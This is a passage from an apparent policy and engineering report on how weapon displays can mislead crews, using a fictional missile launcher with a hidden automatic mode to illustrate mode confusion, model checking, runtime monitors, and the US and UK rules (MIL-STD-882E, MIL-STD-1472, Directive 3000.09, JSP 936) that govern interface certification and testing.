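| 2 | Manual | Standby | Present | STANDBY, track | Goes to state 4 and waits for "fire" |
| 3 | Manual | Ready | Absent | READY, no track | None |
| 4 | Manual | Ready | Present | READY, track | None |
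| 5 | Automatic | Standby | Absent | STANDBY, no track | Goes to state 7 and waits for a track |
| 6 | Automatic | Standby | Present | STANDBY, track | Goes to state 8 and fires |
| 7 | Automatic | Ready | Absent | READY, no track | None |
| 8 | Automatic | Ready | Present | READY, track | None; the launcher is already firing |

The task specification needs two classes, "firing" and "not firing". If the crew trained in manual mode, their user model has four states, one for each screen, in which no missile launches until they press "fire".

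States 2 and 6 look identical to this crew. If they press "set ready" in state 2, the launcher waits, as they expect, but in state 6 it fires while in their user model it is waiting. This mismatch is an error state. It is also a blocking state if the screen announces launches, because the user model doesn't include a launch without pressing "fire", and an augmenting state, because the crew believe they can still choose whether to press "fire".

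An analyst who lists every transition will find that "set ready" is only one of three ways into state 8. The launcher also fires, without any action by the crew, if it is in state 7 and a track appears, or if it is in state 4 and the supervisor selects automatic. Someone who started from a known accident, such as the 2003 F/A-18 loss that followed a "ready" order, might fix the button and miss the other two transitions.

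Training would not solve the problem. A crew that knew about both modes would know only that "set ready" might fire a missile. They could treat every press as an order to fire, but that would defeat the purpose of manual mode.

One repair is to show the mode. Each of the eight states then has its own screen, and a crew who read the screen and know the rules can predict the result of every event. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays also show how the system works in its current mode and what will make it leave that mode. On the launcher, the label could read "AUTOMATIC: fires when ready". But when the supervisor selects automatic in state 4, the label changes at the moment the missile leaves. The interface passes the formal test because the crew's model includes that transition, but the crew get no warning. Adding a rule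 that the launcher accepts a change to automatic only while on standby would prevent the mode change from triggering a launch.

The other repair is to add a consent step, and its effect depends on where the designer puts it. If the software requires confirmation only when someone presses "set ready" with a track present, the step blocks the launch from state 6 but not the other two launches. If the software requires confirmation before every launch, state 8 becomes another state in which the launcher waits, and the hidden mode no longer matters.

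| Design | Screens the crew must distinguish | Routes to a launch the crew would not expect | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mode hidden | 4 | 3 | |
| Mode hidden, consent at "set ready" | 4, plus the prompt | 2 | One more step, and false reassurance |
| Mode hidden, consent before every launch | 4, plus the prompt | 0 | The launcher is no longer automatic |
| Mode shown | 8 | 0, if the crew read the screen | Depends on attention |

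Requiring the crew's consent before every launch is the stronger fix when there is time for it. If an incoming missile leaves 10 seconds to respond and the crew need 15 to assess the track, waiting for consent will leave them without the launcher's protection. In that case it is better to display the mode and restrict when it can change.

### Automating the search

An analyst can check eight states by hand but needs a program, such as a model checker, to check eight thousand. The model checker starts from an initial state, applies every event that could happen next and stores each new state. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more or reaches one that violates a condition the analyst has written. If it finds a violation, it prints the sequence of events that led there.

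*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this technique to an autopilot, looking for behaviour that would surprise pilots. Its example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed "altitude capture", the function that stops the climb at the chosen height. Soon after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched to a separate mode for levelling off smoothly and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the climb rate, which put the autopilot back into an ordinary climb with nothing armed to stop it. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this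 was a small display window that had changed from "ALT" to blank.

Rushby's model of the autopilot has only two variables: which of four modes controls the climb, and whether altitude capture is armed. A third variable represents the pilot's belief that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In this mental model, capture stays on until the aircraft arrives or the pilot turns it off. The condition to check is

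pilot believes capture is on = (capture is armed, or the autopilot is in its levelling-off mode)

The two sides must either both be true or both be false in every reachable state. The program Murφ found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz computer. In that violation, as in the simulator, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a climb rate.

Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had already found the flaw by examining a formal description by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added this change to the model, Murφ found a new surprise, in which selecting "altitude hold" turned capture off while the pilot believed it was still on. Rushby undid that part of the change, and Murφ then found that if the pilot pressed the capture button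 again during levelling-off, capture disarmed but the aircraft levelled off anyway. Rushby made the software ignore the button at that stage, and a search of all seven reachable states found no violation. Each search took about a quarter of a second, so designers have little reason not to repeat it after every change. Rushby did not know whether the model matched the real autopilot, and offered it only to illustrate the method.

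The same technique can test a display. To represent forgetting, Rushby added an event that flips the pilot's belief at random. He also added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and the pilot now checks it before every action. The pilot's belief still differs from the autopilot's state at times, but the two always match immediately after the pilot acts, which Rushby considered sufficient.

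A test that compares the crew's beliefs with reality only after crew actions would not be sufficient for the launcher, because two of the three routes to an unexpected launch involve no action by the crew. A crew who have forgotten that the launcher is in automatic, and have no reason to touch the console, may not look at the mode label until a track appears and the missile launches. The condition for a weapon has to cover automatic events too, and a silent label may not satisfy it.

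### The full-control property

In Rushby's method the analyst has to write a condition for each system. Sébastien Combéfis and Charles Pecheur, of the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium, proposed a general one, called full control. As Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, define it, a mental model allows full control if, after every sequence of observable actions that the machine and the mental model can both follow,

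commands in the mental model = commands available on the machine

observations in the mental model ⊇ observations the machine can produce

The symbol ⊇ means "includes at least". Commands are actions the user controls, and observations are changes the machine makes that the user can notice. The commands must match exactly, because a missing command leaves the user unable to do something and an extra one leads the user to rely on an action that won't work. Extra observations do no harm, since a user can be prepared for an event that never happens.

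The crew's manual-mode model of the launcher fails both conditions in state 8. It includes a "fire" command that no longer has any effect, and it leaves out a launch that the crew did not order. However, this result depends on how the analyst labels the actions. If the screen did not announce launches, and the launcher accepted a useless press of "fire" in state 8, the commands and observations would match in every state, and the basic property would hold even though a missile had launched without the crew's knowledge. Combéfis and Pecheur extend their approach to include operating modes that the user must be able to distinguish, and a weapons analyst would need that extension.

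Software can also generate the smallest mental model that allows full control, by merging machine states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. In *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014) tried this on a partial model of a Boeing 777 autopilot that NASA had built from 38 logic tables. They found a potential mode confusion in the table that controls airspeed. One part of the model had 7,680 states, and the smallest adequate mental model for it had 25 states and 180 transitions.

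That is a large reduction, but few people could keep 180 transitions in mind. Rushby suggests using the size of the simplest adequate mental model to judge whether a system is too complex for people to operate reliably. A designer could therefore reject a formally correct interface because it would be too hard to learn.

### Where the models can be wrong

A proof about a model applies to the weapon only if the code behaves like the model. An analyst's model might allow "fire" only in state 4, while the code still accepts it for half a second after the launcher leaves that state. One remedy is to derive the model from the source code. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) discusses earlier work that did this for infusion pumps and found real design problems at several manufacturers, even with only part of the software. Its own case study concerns a syringe driver and uses SPARK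 Ada, a programming language whose tools can prove properties of the code itself.

AI can help to write the models too. *PAT-Agent* (2025) describes a system that turns a description in ordinary language into input for a model checker. In its user study, participants with no background in formal methods struggled to produce models they could verify without the tool, especially for a complex car system. Participants who had the tool still appear to have spent time validating its intermediate output. Someone has to do this, because a model checker can verify a model that does not match the actual launcher.

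Even when an interface's code matches its formal model, a hardware fault can make the interface behave in ways the model does not allow. *Dealing with Faults During Operations* gives the example of radiation disturbing a chip.

The user model is harder to check against reality than the machine model. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), extracting an accurate mental model from an operator is still difficult. In one proposal it describes, the analyst builds a first version from questionnaires and refines it until they find the smallest safe model. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) instead simulates human thinking and uses software to learn a finite-state model from the simulated person's behaviour. The learned model can include habits that a manual would leave out, but only if the simulation reproduces them.

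Rushby answers that the analyst doesn't need any particular operator's mental model. If a plausible reading of the training material leads to a surprise, the design is prone to error, whoever is at the console. This argument is convincing when the search finds a problem but much less so when it finds nothing, because a tired operator may have forgotten the rule, confused it with another launcher's, or not looked at the screen. Combéfis and colleagues state that they do not model an operator who gets distracted and misses an observation, and only trials with people can show how often that happens.

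The remaining difficulty is the number of states. Eight independent launchers like the one above have 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, joint states, and ten have more than a billion. In 2002 Rushby considered it routine to analyse tens of millions of states, and often far more with methods that handle many states at once. But a real launcher also has ranges, speeds and timers, each with a great many possible values. For this reason, Combéfis and colleagues could not analyse the whole 777 model and worked on parts of it.

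Analysts reduce the number of states to search by leaving out detail. A hundred tracks, each hostile or not, have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the launcher's firing rule depends only on whether at least one is hostile, so a single yes-or-no variable can replace them all. The search is still valid for that rule, but it could not find an error like the reused track number on the Vincennes, because the simplified model has no separate tracks to confuse.

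### Comparing the display with the weapon while it runs

The code, the hardware or the data link may depart from the model, so designers can add a runtime monitor, a separate program that compares the running system with a formal specification. The monitor checks only what the system is doing, so the number of possible states matters much less, but it cannot find a fault before the fault occurs.

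*A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) describes RTLola, a language for writing such monitors, which engineers have used on unmanned helicopters at the German Aerospace Center. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) reports a project with the aircraft maker Volocopter that ended in a test flight in which the monitor sent its results to the remote pilot's ground control station. As a next step, the paper proposes having the monitor trigger a response automatically instead of notifying the pilot.

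A display can be wrong because the data sent to it doesn't match the weapon's state, or because it draws that data incorrectly. Monitors that check for drawing errors are well established. A patent granted in 2004, *Aircraft flat panel display system*, describes a separate processor that calculates where selected points should appear and compares them with what the graphics processor has drawn. *Learning-Based Error Detection System for Advanced Vehicle Instrument Cluster Rendering* (2024) tests a monitor for the warning symbols on a car's dashboard. The monitor caught every significant drawing error and raised no false alarms on correct symbols.

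These monitors would not have helped the launcher's crew, because a correctly drawn "MANUAL" can still be the wrong label. The patent's two processors also take their data from the same sensors, so a radar with the wrong north reference, like the one near Tehran in 2020, would give both the same wrong position. To detect a wrong label, a monitor has to read the launcher's mode from the launcher itself and compare it with what the crew can see.

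Few developers seem to make this kind of comparison. In a 2025 survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 16% of respondents reported cross-checking that commanded actions had their intended results, but only 34 people answered the question.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what the designer of a monitor should specify. The list applies to the launcher as follows.

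| What to specify | Example for the launcher |
| --- | --- |
| The assumption | The mode on the crew's screen is the launcher's actual mode |
| The signal and how often it arrives | The launcher reports its mode twice a second |
| The rule for deciding that the assumption has failed | Two mismatches in a row, or no report for one second |
| The response and its deadline | Replace the label with "MODE UNKNOWN" and block new launches within 0.1 seconds |
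| Who resolves it | The supervisor, after speaking to the crew |

The rule requires two mismatches in a row to reduce false alarms. At two reports a second, the monitor makes 7,200 comparisons an hour. If one in 10,000 fails because of a corrupted message, acting on a single mismatch would block the launcher about 17 times a day. If the errors are independent, two in a row would occur about once in 19 months. Corrupted messages tend to come in bursts, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second mismatch adds another half-second of delay, during which the crew could press "set ready" while looking at the wrong label.

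The designer can close that gap by having the console send the displayed mode along with the command. The launcher would then receive "set ready; screen shows manual" and reject the command if the launcher was in automatic. This check takes the crew no extra time, but it doesn't help when a track appears while the launcher is already in state 7, so the monitor is still needed.

A monitor can also fail, for instance by using old data or producing so many alerts that people ignore them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying what happens when a monitor fails, and keeping critical protection on the machine itself in case remote monitoring stops. This choice is difficult for the launcher, because blocking every launch when the monitor fails would let an enemy who can jam its signal disable the launcher. But if launches can continue, the crew may go on trusting a label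 that is no longer being checked.

*A Three-fold Approach towards Increased Assurance Levels for Interactive Systems* combines three methods for a cockpit control panel. It uses a formal description to catch design faults, pairs each interface component with a monitor to catch hardware faults, and runs components in separate compartments. Combining them makes sense because each catches faults that the others miss.

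### Around a learned component

All of this assumes that someone can write down what the software should do, which nobody can do for a detector that learned to recognise vehicles from examples. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so testing them all is impossible. Even a computer fast enough to do so would have nothing to check the detector's answers against, because no rule defines a tank in terms of pixels.

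To check the software around the detector, the analyst can replace the detector in the model with an event that may produce any label at any moment. The model then has more behaviours than the real system. Rushby points out that if such a model never reaches a forbidden state, a more constrained system won't either. The launcher example already works this way, since its hostile track can appear or vanish at any time for any reason.

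An analyst could prove that in manual mode the launcher never fires without the crew's command, however badly the detector performs. The analyst could also prove that an approval lapses when the detector changes its label, that the screen shows the detector's latest output and how old it is, and that the launcher never aims outside a set sector or fires more than two missiles before someone resets it. These proofs would still hold if the detector were replaced, provided the new one connects to the rest of the software in the same way.

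None of this shows that a track labelled hostile is hostile. A person has some chance to catch a wrong label in manual mode, but in automatic mode the detector's label is in effect the command to fire. The proofs then only limit where, when and how often the launcher can act on a wrong label.

A monitor can check for signs that the detector is getting worse, such as lower confidence or images unlike its training data. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends tracking how often people intervene, because a gradual rise can reveal a shrinking safety margin before a failure does. If a crew overruled two of the detector's first 100 labels and nine of the next 100, the supervisor would have reason to switch the launcher to manual before anyone knew the cause.

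## Certifying and approving the interface

Before US troops get a weapon, its developers must grade the software for safety, usually design the screens to a human-factors standard, and obtain a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Only some of these requirements cover the display, and the strictest often don't. None of the main US rules requires developers to compare a model of the weapon with a model of its operator.

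### How the safety standard grades software

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to follow MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety. The department issued edition E in 2012 and amended it in September 2023 without giving it a new letter.

Under the standard, an analyst lists the hazards and grades each by the worst harm it could cause. The top grade, "catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower grades are "critical", "marginal" and "negligible". Because one death is enough, almost any hazard that involves a missile is graded catastrophic.

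For hardware, the analyst combines severity with probability, which past failures help to estimate. Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are in the code from the start and appear whenever certain inputs trigger them, so past failures are a poor guide to probability. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has.

| Control category | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for anyone or anything to intervene in time |
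| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to intervene; or displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
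| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information |

("Semi-autonomous" has a different meaning here from the one in Directive 3000.09, which depends on who selects the target.)

A matrix then combines the control category with the severity to give a criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
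| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the software needs. At index 1, the developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 drops the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety work. Developers can skip required work, but they must record the resulting risk, and someone with enough authority must accept it.

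### The same hazard graded twice

Suppose an air-defence launcher shoots down an airliner because its software labelled the aircraft hostile. The severity is catastrophic however the launch comes about.

Software that fires a weapon by itself, leaving nobody time to stop it, belongs in category 1 and gets index 1. Index 1 requires analysis of everything down to the code.

If the software only draws a red symbol and an operator decides whether to fire, the operator can leave the airliner unharmed by doing nothing. Avoiding the mishap therefore requires no action, so on the most literal reading the software is in category 4, with index 3, and nobody has to analyse its design or code. Such an analysis would probably have found the stationary IFF window and the silent release of track numbers on the Vincennes.

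Category 2 includes some displays, but its wording fits warnings better than target symbols. If the launcher fires automatically unless the operator presses "stop", the operator has to act on the display to prevent the mishap, which puts the display in category 2, with index 1. The same red symbol, with the same fault, can therefore get index 1 when the launcher fires unless the operator stops it, and index 3 when it fires only if the operator tells it to.

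This difference makes sense if the operator catches most of the software's mistakes. Let p be the chance that the software labels an airliner hostile, and c the share of those errors that the operator catches:

chance of a wrongful shot = p × (1 − c)

If an operator catches a fraction c of the software's errors before firing, software that only informs the operator can be wrong 1/(1 − c) times as often as software that fires by itself, for the same overall risk.

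| Errors the operator catches | How much more often the informing software can be wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times |

An operator with ten minutes and a second source of information might catch 95%. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. An operator with ten seconds and only the symbol will catch very little, so the lower grade isn't justified in that case. The witnesses in Oliverio's report who complained about the speed of targeting were in effect worried that c is falling.

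Under the standard, an analyst can choose a stricter category. A display that informs critical decisions can go in category 3, which gives index 2, and a military service can approve its own version of the definitions. But the people developing the weapon largely make that choice, and they also have to pay for the extra analysis. Making the category depend on time would be safer. If checking a symbol against separate evidence takes longer than the operator will have, the software behind the symbol should be in the same category as software that fires the weapon.

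This would be expensive for a display built on commercial mapping software. It would achieve less for a machine-learning detector, because the detector's errors come mostly from its trained settings rather than from readable code. A designer could reduce the cost by separating out the small part of the software that shows the mode, the target's identity and the age of the data, and applying full rigour only to that part.

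### The human-factors standard

MIL-STD-1472 (edition H, 2020) contains the US military's design criteria for controls, displays and workspaces. Some of its rules are specific enough for a reviewer to reject a display that breaks them. The standard has long required an indicator light to show how the equipment has responded, not merely the position of a control. It has also prohibited using an unlit indicator to mean that an action is complete. The panel at Three Mile Island would have broken both rules, and a SAFE label that turns green when the operator presses the button would break the first. The standard has also long required the failure of a display to be immediately apparent to its user.

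These rules work well for the present state of a piece of equipment, which an inspector can compare with the screen, but they help less with what the weapon will do next. An inspector could confirm that the launcher in the previous section is ready, and that its screen correctly reads READY, without learning that a change of mode at another post would fire it. To find that out, the inspector would also need to examine the control logic.

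A manufacturer must follow the standard only as far as the contract requires, and the government can tailor it to the project. The manufacturer typically supplies task analyses, drawings or mock-ups of the screens, and test reports. The government's programme office accepts or rejects these, and no outside body certifies the interface.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of a screen

The directive's interface clauses apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense issued them in 2012 and revised them in 2023.

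| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | The same, "such as by clearly indicating" which actions belong to the operator and which to the system |
| System status | "Traceable feedback" | "Transparent feedback" |
| Controls | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | The same |
| Technology and data | No matching clause | Relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain the technologies and data sources |

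Neither edition defines "traceable" or "transparent". In ordinary use, feedback is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source, such as the sensor reading behind a SAFE label, and transparent if the operator can see what is going on. Traceability is more useful to an investigator, and transparency to an operator about to fire. A screen can have either without the other. For example, a plain green label may be clear but give no clue to where it came from. The 2023 edition still provides for tracing by calling for auditable data sources, but it no longer ties that requirement to the status display.

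The new words about operator and system actions are the more valuable change, because they cover what the weapon will do next. The launcher with the hidden mode would have trouble meeting them, because its crew cannot tell whether "set ready" leaves the decision to fire with them or hands it to the software. However, "such as by" makes the new words only an example of how to make an interface understandable, so a manufacturer could argue that it had achieved the same result through training.

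The 2023 edition also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of failure, so developers can't dismiss a misleading screen as the operator's problem. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and leaves others to set those levels.

The 2012 edition required a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform, if it lost communications, not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition omits this rule. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still includes much of the same restriction, but the older wording was useful because it gave testers a specific situation to test.

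Some software that shapes an operator's view may fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. The Maven Smart System, for example, ranks targets and suggests weapons but has no weapons of its own. If the Pentagon classes it as planning software, these interface clauses don't apply to it. CSIS's proposal to treat target-selecting software as a weapon system would bring such software under the directive.

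### Two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding review. A working group of officials from across the department supports the reviewers.

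At the development review, the three officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The interface is named only in the fielding review, when the officials must verify that it is understandable and gives transparent feedback, and that people have demonstrated they can use the weapon with appropriate judgement and care. The fielding checklist leaves out the example about operator and system actions.

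By the time an interface comes up for certification, the manufacturer has written the software and trained people to use it. Changing a button's label may still be easy, but changing who can switch modes, and when, could mean redesigning the control logic and repeating tests. The development review would be a better time to inspect a mode table, which takes almost no effort to produce at that stage.

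The reviewers' checklists include system safety, but the instructions they cite alongside it deal mostly with cybersecurity and procurement. The directive cites MIL-STD-882E elsewhere. The checklists do not include a question about which control category the developers gave the display, though that one question would be worth adding.

### Weapons that skip the reviews

The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

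- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects

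The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The second group was also extended that year to cover networked defences, where the weapon need not be at the site it protects.

The exemptions would cover many of the cases in the earlier sections. On the Vincennes, the captain selected the target and turned the key, so a similar weapon with no autonomous mode would count as semi-autonomous. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles would probably qualify as supervised defence of an installation. Neither would need the three signatures today, but both would have to meet the interface clauses.

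Defensive weapons leave the operator the least time to notice a wrong symbol, so a review of the screen would be more useful for them than for a slow drone whose operator can look twice. There is still a reasonable case for exempting them, because they have existed for decades, they engage missiles and aircraft, and a crew under attack may have no alternative. The Pentagon is also trying to field more of them quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that destroy drones.

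The service that owns the weapon normally decides whether it is exempt from review, and the department's guidance must require the service to document its reasoning. The working group gives advice on request. The directive's text and flowchart could lead a service to different answers about a drone like the Altius, if the drone does have a setting that lets it strike without a person's approval and the service plans to leave that setting off. The text requires review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but the flowchart allows an exemption for a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. Commanders couldn't turn the setting on later without specific approval, because the directive requires it for any use outside a weapon's exemption.

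### Modified weapons and waivers

A modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval. The list does not include the interface, so if a manufacturer removed the mode label from the launcher's screen but left the control logic unchanged, that would not by itself trigger a senior review. The service would still have to consider further testing.

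Changes to a machine-learning detector are harder to classify. Retraining it on new images may alter which vehicles it labels as tanks without changing the algorithm, in the sense of the written procedure. The directive does not define "substantially" or specify whether retraining counts as a substantial change.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense notes that the waiver can cover either review or both. In 2012 the department specified that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review, as do separate policies that the clause does not mention. A weapon granted a waiver most likely still needs a legal review, without the three officials having to confirm it.

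### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the memorandum ordering an update of the directive, which made the update due by 3 September. In July, Just Security still described it as pending. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new edition by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but that notice need not be public.

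The White House memorandum gives some idea of what a new edition should contain. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A display would be essential for this. The memorandum also requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to review the directive every year. It calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules that affect these weapons may never be public.

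Responsibility for designing interfaces may also shift. The directive currently assigns it to the military services, special operations command and the defence agencies. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin initial operations by October 2027, with "service-like authorities" and a say in acquisition. If the command buys its own weapons, a revised directive will need to specify whether the command is also responsible for designing their interfaces.

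### The UK's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence published the main part of JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The policy implements principles the ministry adopted two years earlier. One of them requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that the means of achieving this be an explicit part of the design, so training alone would be a weak remedy for a confusing display.

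Under JSP 936, defence organisations assess the ethical risks of AI projects and appoint senior officers for responsible AI. Riskier projects go to more senior people for approval. The policy covers the whole life of a system and a wide range of uses, so it could apply to targeting software that the US directive leaves out. But the policy is about AI, and the fictional launcher follows a few handwritten rules. If nobody classes those rules as AI, the launcher's hidden mode would fall under the UK's older safety and human-factors policies.

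### Legal reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires the protocol's parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The UK is a party and the United States is not, but US policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s, and Directive 3000.09 extends this requirement to modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

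Article 36 doesn't mention displays or list the evidence a reviewer needs. The reviewer's usual concerns include whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For a weapon that depends on a screen, missile accuracy alone can't answer the second question, because a missile that lands within a metre of its aim point can still hit a bus that the display shows as a tank. A careful reviewer would want to know what evidence the operator sees, how old it can be, and how long the operator has to check it.

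But the review traditionally considers a weapon's normal or expected use. A lawyer could find the launcher lawful when the crew know its mode, and approve it on the condition that they do. That condition protects people only if the screen lets the crew tell which mode the launcher is in.

### Evidence, signatures and secrecy

| Rule | Evidence about the interface | Who signs | What outsiders usually cannot see |
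| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIL-STD-882E | Hazard analysis, control category and test results for display software | The service's acquisition executive for high risks, lower officials for the rest; users' representative must agree to high and serious risks | The hazard records and accepted risks |
| MIL-STD-1472 | Task analyses, mock-ups and test reports, as the contract requires | The government's programme office | The reports and any rules the contract dropped |
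| Directive 3000.09 senior reviews | Demonstration that trained operators can understand and use the interface | Three senior officials at each review | Which weapons went through, and the result |
| JSP 936 | Evidence that users can understand the AI and its output | The project's approving authority, more senior for higher risks | Assessments of individual projects |
| Legal review | No fixed list | Government or military lawyers | The review itself; Article 36 does not require publication |

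The secrecy around the US senior reviews extends beyond technical details. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone, or would go, through the process. Congress may learn more, because a legislative provision summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires notice to the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, though it may have a classified annex.

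Militaries have good reason to keep a screen's weaknesses secret, because an enemy could exploit a display that freezes when the link drops. An enemy would probably gain less from knowing how many weapons reviewers had sent back.

### Whether the rules can fail anything

People who consider the rules adequate can point out that a directive has to cover everything from a ship's gun to a drone swarm, and that detailed requirements belong in the standards beneath it. Just Security cites a 2016 US statement that the standard of "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. It argues that the Pentagon should clarify its definitions but that no overhaul is needed. The Pentagon kept the core of the policy when it updated the directive in 2023, according to an official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone,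 2023).

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. It objects to autonomous weapons much more broadly, but the interface clauses illustrate the problem of vagueness. A manufacturer defending the launcher with the hidden mode could argue that its crew was trained, that READY was accurate feedback on status, and that the manual had clear procedures for switching it on and off. One reviewer might well reject those arguments, but another could accept them without either misreading the directive.

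The Pentagon's own statements also suggest that the policy is easy to misread. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department cites the directive to support its claim that a person has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous functions. The directive doesn't require this, and Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and others often cite a requirement that doesn't exist. Officials who believe that a person always approves the shot have less reason to worry about what the screen shows when nobody has approved it.

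The critics have the better argument about the interface. The rules that a screen can clearly fail are in MIL-STD-1472, but a contract can drop them, and they deal mainly with the equipment's present state. The directive covers the next action, but only as an example. A more testable clause could require a mode table for every weapon and a search showing that no sequence of events leads to a launch that would surprise a trained operator reading the screen. The search would be impossible for the whole of a large system, as developers would object, but it is feasible for the part that decides when to fire, which is usually much smaller.

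According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would instead write the existing review process into law. It would also require ways to supervise and stop a weapon, a fallback to manual control, and "adequate monitoring data" for the people controlling it. A law would be harder for a future defence secretary to discard than a directive, but "adequate" leaves reviewers with much the same problem as "transparent". The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that these weapons work as expected, although the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

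## Testing with operators and retesting after software changes

Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, people must demonstrate that they can use it with appropriate judgement. Directive 3000.09 does not specify how difficult that demonstration must be. A recently trained crew will usually do well in clear weather with officials watching. A trial is more useful if the display is sometimes wrong when the crew has no particular reason to suspect it.

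### A trial of the crew and the weapon together

Suppose the designers of the fictional launcher have added a mode label to its screen. Testers put a trained crew at a real console and connect it to a simulated launcher, radar and supervisor. At random moments they freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask:

- Which mode is the launcher in?
- What will it do if you press "set ready" now?
- What will it do if a hostile track appears and you do nothing?

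Testers then compare the crew's answers with the launcher's log. A crew that gets the mode wrong has missed or forgotten the label. If the crew gets the mode right but the next action wrong, it has misunderstood the rule behind the label. Aviation researchers developed this technique in the 1980s. One drawback is that asking about the mode reminds the crew to watch it. Testers can reduce this effect by asking about many other things and by running some sessions without freezes.

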